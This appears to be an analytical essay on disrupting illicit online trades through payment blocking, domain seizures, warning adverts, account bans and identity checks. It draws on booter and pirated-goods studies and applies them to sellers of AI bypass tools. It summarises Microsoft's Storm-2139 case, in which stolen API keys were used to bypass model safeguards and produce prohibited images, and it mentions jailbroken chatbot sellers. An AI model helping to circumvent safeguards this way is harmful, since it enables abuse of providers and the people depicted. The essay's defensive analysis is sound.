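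A seller who loses a payment account can also lose money already earned. Banks that accept risky sellers commonly hold back 10% of each seller's revenue for up to 180 days to cover refunds and fines. The hypothetical seller with 50 customers takes in $500 a week, so the bank would be holding about $1,300. If finding another bank takes two weeks, the seller also loses $1,000 in sales. The total loss of $2,300 is more than the $2,000 it cost to develop the tool, and better coding software would not recover any of that loss.

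### What complaints to banks achieved

Soon afterwards, companies began to use this weakness by buying counterfeit versions of their own products and complaining to the card networks, which could fine the seller's bank. For *Priceless* (2012), McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues had been placing test orders with 40 sales operations for two years, and they obtained the dates of many of the complaints. In all but a few cases, the seller stopped using an account within 30 days of a complaint about it.

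The table compares these accounts with others that sellers stopped using although nobody had complained. It gives the result of the researchers' next order from the same seller.

| Next order | Medicines, no complaint (141 accounts) | Medicines, complaint (32) | Software, no complaint (44) | Software, complaint (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Went through a different bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
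| No further successful order | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

Complaints clearly forced sellers to change banks. They did not stop people from selling medicines, since the researchers' orders failed slightly less often after a complaint than without one. Sellers of pirated software were more than twice as likely to stop taking orders, but with only 16 accounts, the difference could be partly due to chance.

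The evidence for software is much stronger because it includes sellers' own messages. In late November 2011, one operation told the people who advertised for it that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. Someone wrote on a Russian-language forum, "The sun is setting on the OEM era", referring to pirated software, and a week later a member reported that all such operations had closed. McCoy and colleagues attribute this to the persistence of a large software company, which had complained about every seller and then about each new account, so that even banks that specialised in risky customers had little reason to accept the sellers.

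Two software sellers kept their banks by removing the complaining company's products and continuing to sell other companies' products. Sellers of medicines increasingly lied to the card networks about what they sold. They mislabelled about 10% of transactions in 2010 and about 70% by mid-2012, for example as cosmetics or groceries. Some also asked new customers for photo ID to keep out investigators. This frightened away real customers, and one advertiser complained that only about 10% of orders were going through.

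Blocking card payments could hurt companies that sell bypass tools openly, such as those that reword essays to defeat AI detectors. Sellers of criminal chatbots often take cryptocurrency, which card networks can't block, but many customers won't switch to a less convenient way of paying. After PayPal closed accounts linked to vDOS, a large attack-for-hire website, only 11% of the customers who had used PayPal switched to Bitcoin. If the hypothetical seller's 50 customers behaved the same way, five or six would remain. Together they would pay about $55 a week, less than the seller's running costs of $100. Real businesses can have larger profit margins, and vDOS probably stayed profitable until police arrested its operators.

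### Websites that sell attacks

vDOS was a "booter", a website that sells denial-of-service attacks. Such an attack floods a home connection or a website with so much traffic that it stops working. Subscriptions typically cost $10 to $20 a month. Booters are a useful precedent for cheap AI-written code because the source code of many of them had already leaked, so a new seller could get the software for free.

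*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) compared weekly attacks with the number expected from the trend and the time of year. It used decoy machines that record one common kind of attack. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studied two later rounds of website seizures with similar methods and more data.

| Event | Date | Fall in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
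| HackForums, a hacking forum, closes its booter section | October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| British court sentences a man over vDOS | December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Police seize Webstresser and arrest its alleged administrators | April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| US court sentences an author of the Mirai attack software, among other actions | October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 domains and announces three arrests | December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |
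| FBI seizes 49 domains | December 2022 | 20–40% | At most about 6 weeks |
| FBI seizes 13 more | May 2023 | No clear effect | – |

None of these events reduced attacks for long. A 32% fall for ten weeks prevents about 3.2 weeks' worth of the attacks booters would otherwise have launched, or 6% of a year's total. By the same calculation, closing the forum section prevented 3.9 weeks' worth, and the December 2022 seizures prevented at most 2.4.

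Even these figures may be too high. Collier and colleagues first looked for unusual dips in the data and then matched them to events, which makes it easier to mistake a coincidence for the effect of an intervention. Differences between countries suggest that at least some of the effect was real. After the Webstresser seizure, attacks fell significantly in the United States and Germany but not in Russia. They more than doubled in the Netherlands, probably because booter users were retaliating against the Dutch police. Vu and colleagues warn that attacks often fall around Christmas, so their estimate for December 2022 is an upper limit. Some of these researchers had helped the police plan the operation, which makes their finding of a modest effect more believable.

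The later seizures did more damage to individual sellers than to the trade. Of the 48 booters hit in December 2022, 25 came back, typically within a day, but with 80% to 90% fewer visitors. The other 23 never returned. One operator tried to sell the source code, and another advertised for freelance programming work. Attacks recovered because the two largest booters, which accounted for more than half of the attacks that booters reported, survived both rounds of seizures, and new small ones opened. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* notes that attacks sometimes rose above their earlier level.

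### Warning the customers

Police have also tried to deter buyers. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency paid for search adverts telling people in the UK who looked for booters that denial-of-service attacks were illegal. The adverts cost a few thousand pounds. During those months, the number of attacks on British targets stopped growing, while attacks on American targets grew faster than before. Growth resumed soon after the adverts stopped, though Collier and colleagues describe the reduction as lasting. Similar campaigns elsewhere in Europe had mixed results.

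In 2022 the agency went further and set up fake booters. When people tried to register, the sites warned them about the law. The sites attracted only 7,001 visits in two months, and most were inactive after about a week. But the agency mainly wanted buyers to suspect that any new booter might belong to the police. Forum posts suggest this partly worked, because members began warning each other about the traps and seemed more worried about arrest than five years earlier.

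Adverts like these might deter curious teenagers from buying a jailbroken chatbot, but they would have less effect on people who already know that what they want to do is illegal.

### Microsoft and Storm-2139

The best-documented legal action against sellers of AI bypass tools is Microsoft's lawsuit against a group it calls Storm-2139. Microsoft discovered in late July 2024 that someone was using its customers' API keys to make prohibited content, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*. That December, it sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia.

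Microsoft alleges that the group collected keys that customers had accidentally exposed on public websites. Some members wrote software that used the keys to reach OpenAI's models on Microsoft's servers and bypass the safeguards. Others adapted these tools and sold access to them, along with instructions. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that users produced thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities made without their consent. It also lists three users who gained illegal access but don't seem to have made anything Microsoft prohibits.

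The court let Microsoft seize a website that the group depended on. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) reports that after the court papers became public that January, members speculated about who the defendants were, some published the personal details of Microsoft's lawyers, and several people believed to be members wrote to the lawyers to blame each other. In February, Microsoft named four defendants, whom it places in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It dropped its claims against a fifth person, in Illinois, to avoid complicating a possible criminal case, and said it was preparing to refer the matter to law enforcement in the United States and abroad.

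Law360's listing for *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) includes the seizure but no judgment. The members' reaction shows that they were frightened. Microsoft argues that it also shows a powerful deterrent effect, but gives no figures on how many stolen keys people were using before and after the seizure. The wider trade continued, since sellers were still offering stolen AI access in 2026.

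Members kept much of their software in public code repositories, so they still had the tools after losing a website, and AI could now help somebody rewrite them anyway. But a new program is no use to the group without working keys, so cancelling exposed keys quickly would do more lasting damage than seizing a site, although thieves can also now write software more easily to search for new keys.

### Banned accounts and verified users

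A company can ban an account immediately, without going to court. A ban achieves less when another account is cheaper to get, and some sellers of stolen accounts promise free replacements. Counts of closed accounts don't show how many of the banned users came back with new ones.

Closing the shops that sell accounts may work better than banning the accounts one at a time. In December 2023 Microsoft obtained a court order against a group it calls Storm-1152. Microsoft's *Disrupting the gateway services to cybercrime* describes the group's websites, one of which sold fraudulent Outlook accounts while others sold ways past security checks. Immediately after the websites were seized, Microsoft saw sign-ups fall by about 60%, close to the share it had been suspending as abusive. This is the clearest before-and-after figure for accounts, but it concerns e-mail, and Microsoft does not report how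 long the fall lasted.

Verified access gives people a reason to identify themselves. OpenAI's 2026 programme for security workers, for example, offers fewer restrictions in return for a government ID check and a hardware-backed login key.

Suppose that each day 9,900 professionals and 100 criminals ask a model to write a program that exploits a software flaw. If the developer refuses everyone, it stops all 100 criminals but also turns away all 9,900 professionals. Suppose it instead serves only verified users, and 90% of the professionals but only 5% of the criminals can get verified. It then serves 8,910 professionals, turns away 990, and helps five criminals. The developer has to decide whether serving those professionals is worth helping the five criminals.

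We have little evidence about the real percentages. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its Mythos models, but so few people had access that it could easily have found none even with poor vetting. A developer could learn more by admitting applicants in a random order and comparing how often those admitted early and those still waiting misused its models.

### Objections

Many sellers move or change their names, as the returning booters and the many products called WormGPT show, but moving sets them back. A booter that reopened within a day still lost most of its visitors, and a seller of medicines who found another bank could lose whatever money the old one was holding. The trade as a whole is harder to reduce, because customers can go to a competitor. The effects of a measure seem to last longer when it reaches all the sellers at once, as the campaign against pirated software did.

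People can also beat identity checks. At the prices described earlier, a faked check adds at least $18 to the cost of an account, which is a small obstacle for somebody who needs one account but a larger obstacle for a reseller who needs hundreds. Requiring a hardware-backed key makes stolen logins harder to use, but a person with a false identity can still register their own key.

Verification burdens honest people. *Censoring Sex*, a study of how payment platforms regulate sexual expression, argues that the platforms' restrictions fall disproportionately on small businesses and individuals. A general ban on payments for "bypass tools" could harm independent security researchers in the same way. The complaints that McCoy and colleagues studied were narrower because each began with a test purchase from a particular seller. People who can't get official access may also turn to worse suppliers,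 as some academics did with unofficial resellers. A developer can reduce the burden by asking for identification only for its riskiest features.

These measures don't affect someone who runs an unlocked open-weight model at home. Blocking payments could affect people who charge to install such a model, but not people who download one for free. So for any task an open-weight model can do, raising the cost of payments and accounts mainly affects people who lack the equipment or skill to run one.

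### If coding becomes ten times cheaper

The table applies the test to each measure.

| Measure | What has to be replaced | Does cheaper coding help? | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking card payments | A willing bank | Hardly | Pirated-software sellers closed; most sellers of medicines changed banks |
| Seizing websites | The site and its visitors | Only with the site | 80–90% fewer visitors to reopened booters; attacks recovered within about ten weeks |
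| Closing a place to advertise | Somewhere buyers will look | Hardly | Attacks down 30% for 13 weeks |
| Warning adverts | Buyers' confidence | No | No growth in attacks on British targets for about six months |
| Cancelling stolen keys | Working keys | Somewhat, in finding more | Not measured |
| Banning accounts | Accounts | A lot, if sign-up is automatic | Not measured for AI; e-mail sign-ups fell 60% after one seller lost its sites |
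| Checking identities | Documents, faces or stolen accounts | Partly | Not measured for AI |

Cheaper coding lowers the cost of getting past some measures much more than others, as an example with invented programming costs shows. Suppose a reseller needs 35 accounts, and automating the sign-ups takes $700 of programming and $70 of phone numbers. If coding becomes ten times cheaper, the total falls from $770 to $140, or by 82%. If each account also has to pass an identity check that costs $18 to fake, the total falls from $1,400 to $770, or by 45%. For the seller who lost $2,300 along with a payment account, suppose that connecting the website to a new bank takes another $200 of programming. The same drop in coding costs then lowers the total from $2,500 to $2,320, or by 7%.

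These answers could change as AI takes over work other than coding. Collier and colleagues recommended that police target the people who manage booters' servers, because the job is tedious, has low status and requires some technical skill. That was good advice when only a person could do the job. An AI agent can now do some of it, so arresting a server manager may disrupt a service less. If AI also becomes good at producing false documents and live video, identity checks will become much less useful too.

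Cheaper software can help the police too. A fake booter is an ordinary website with a registration form, so the police could use a coding agent to build hundreds, each with its own name and design. They could create fake jailbreak sellers just as easily. Buyers would then have to worry about the police as well as fraud, and real sellers would find it harder to prove they were real.
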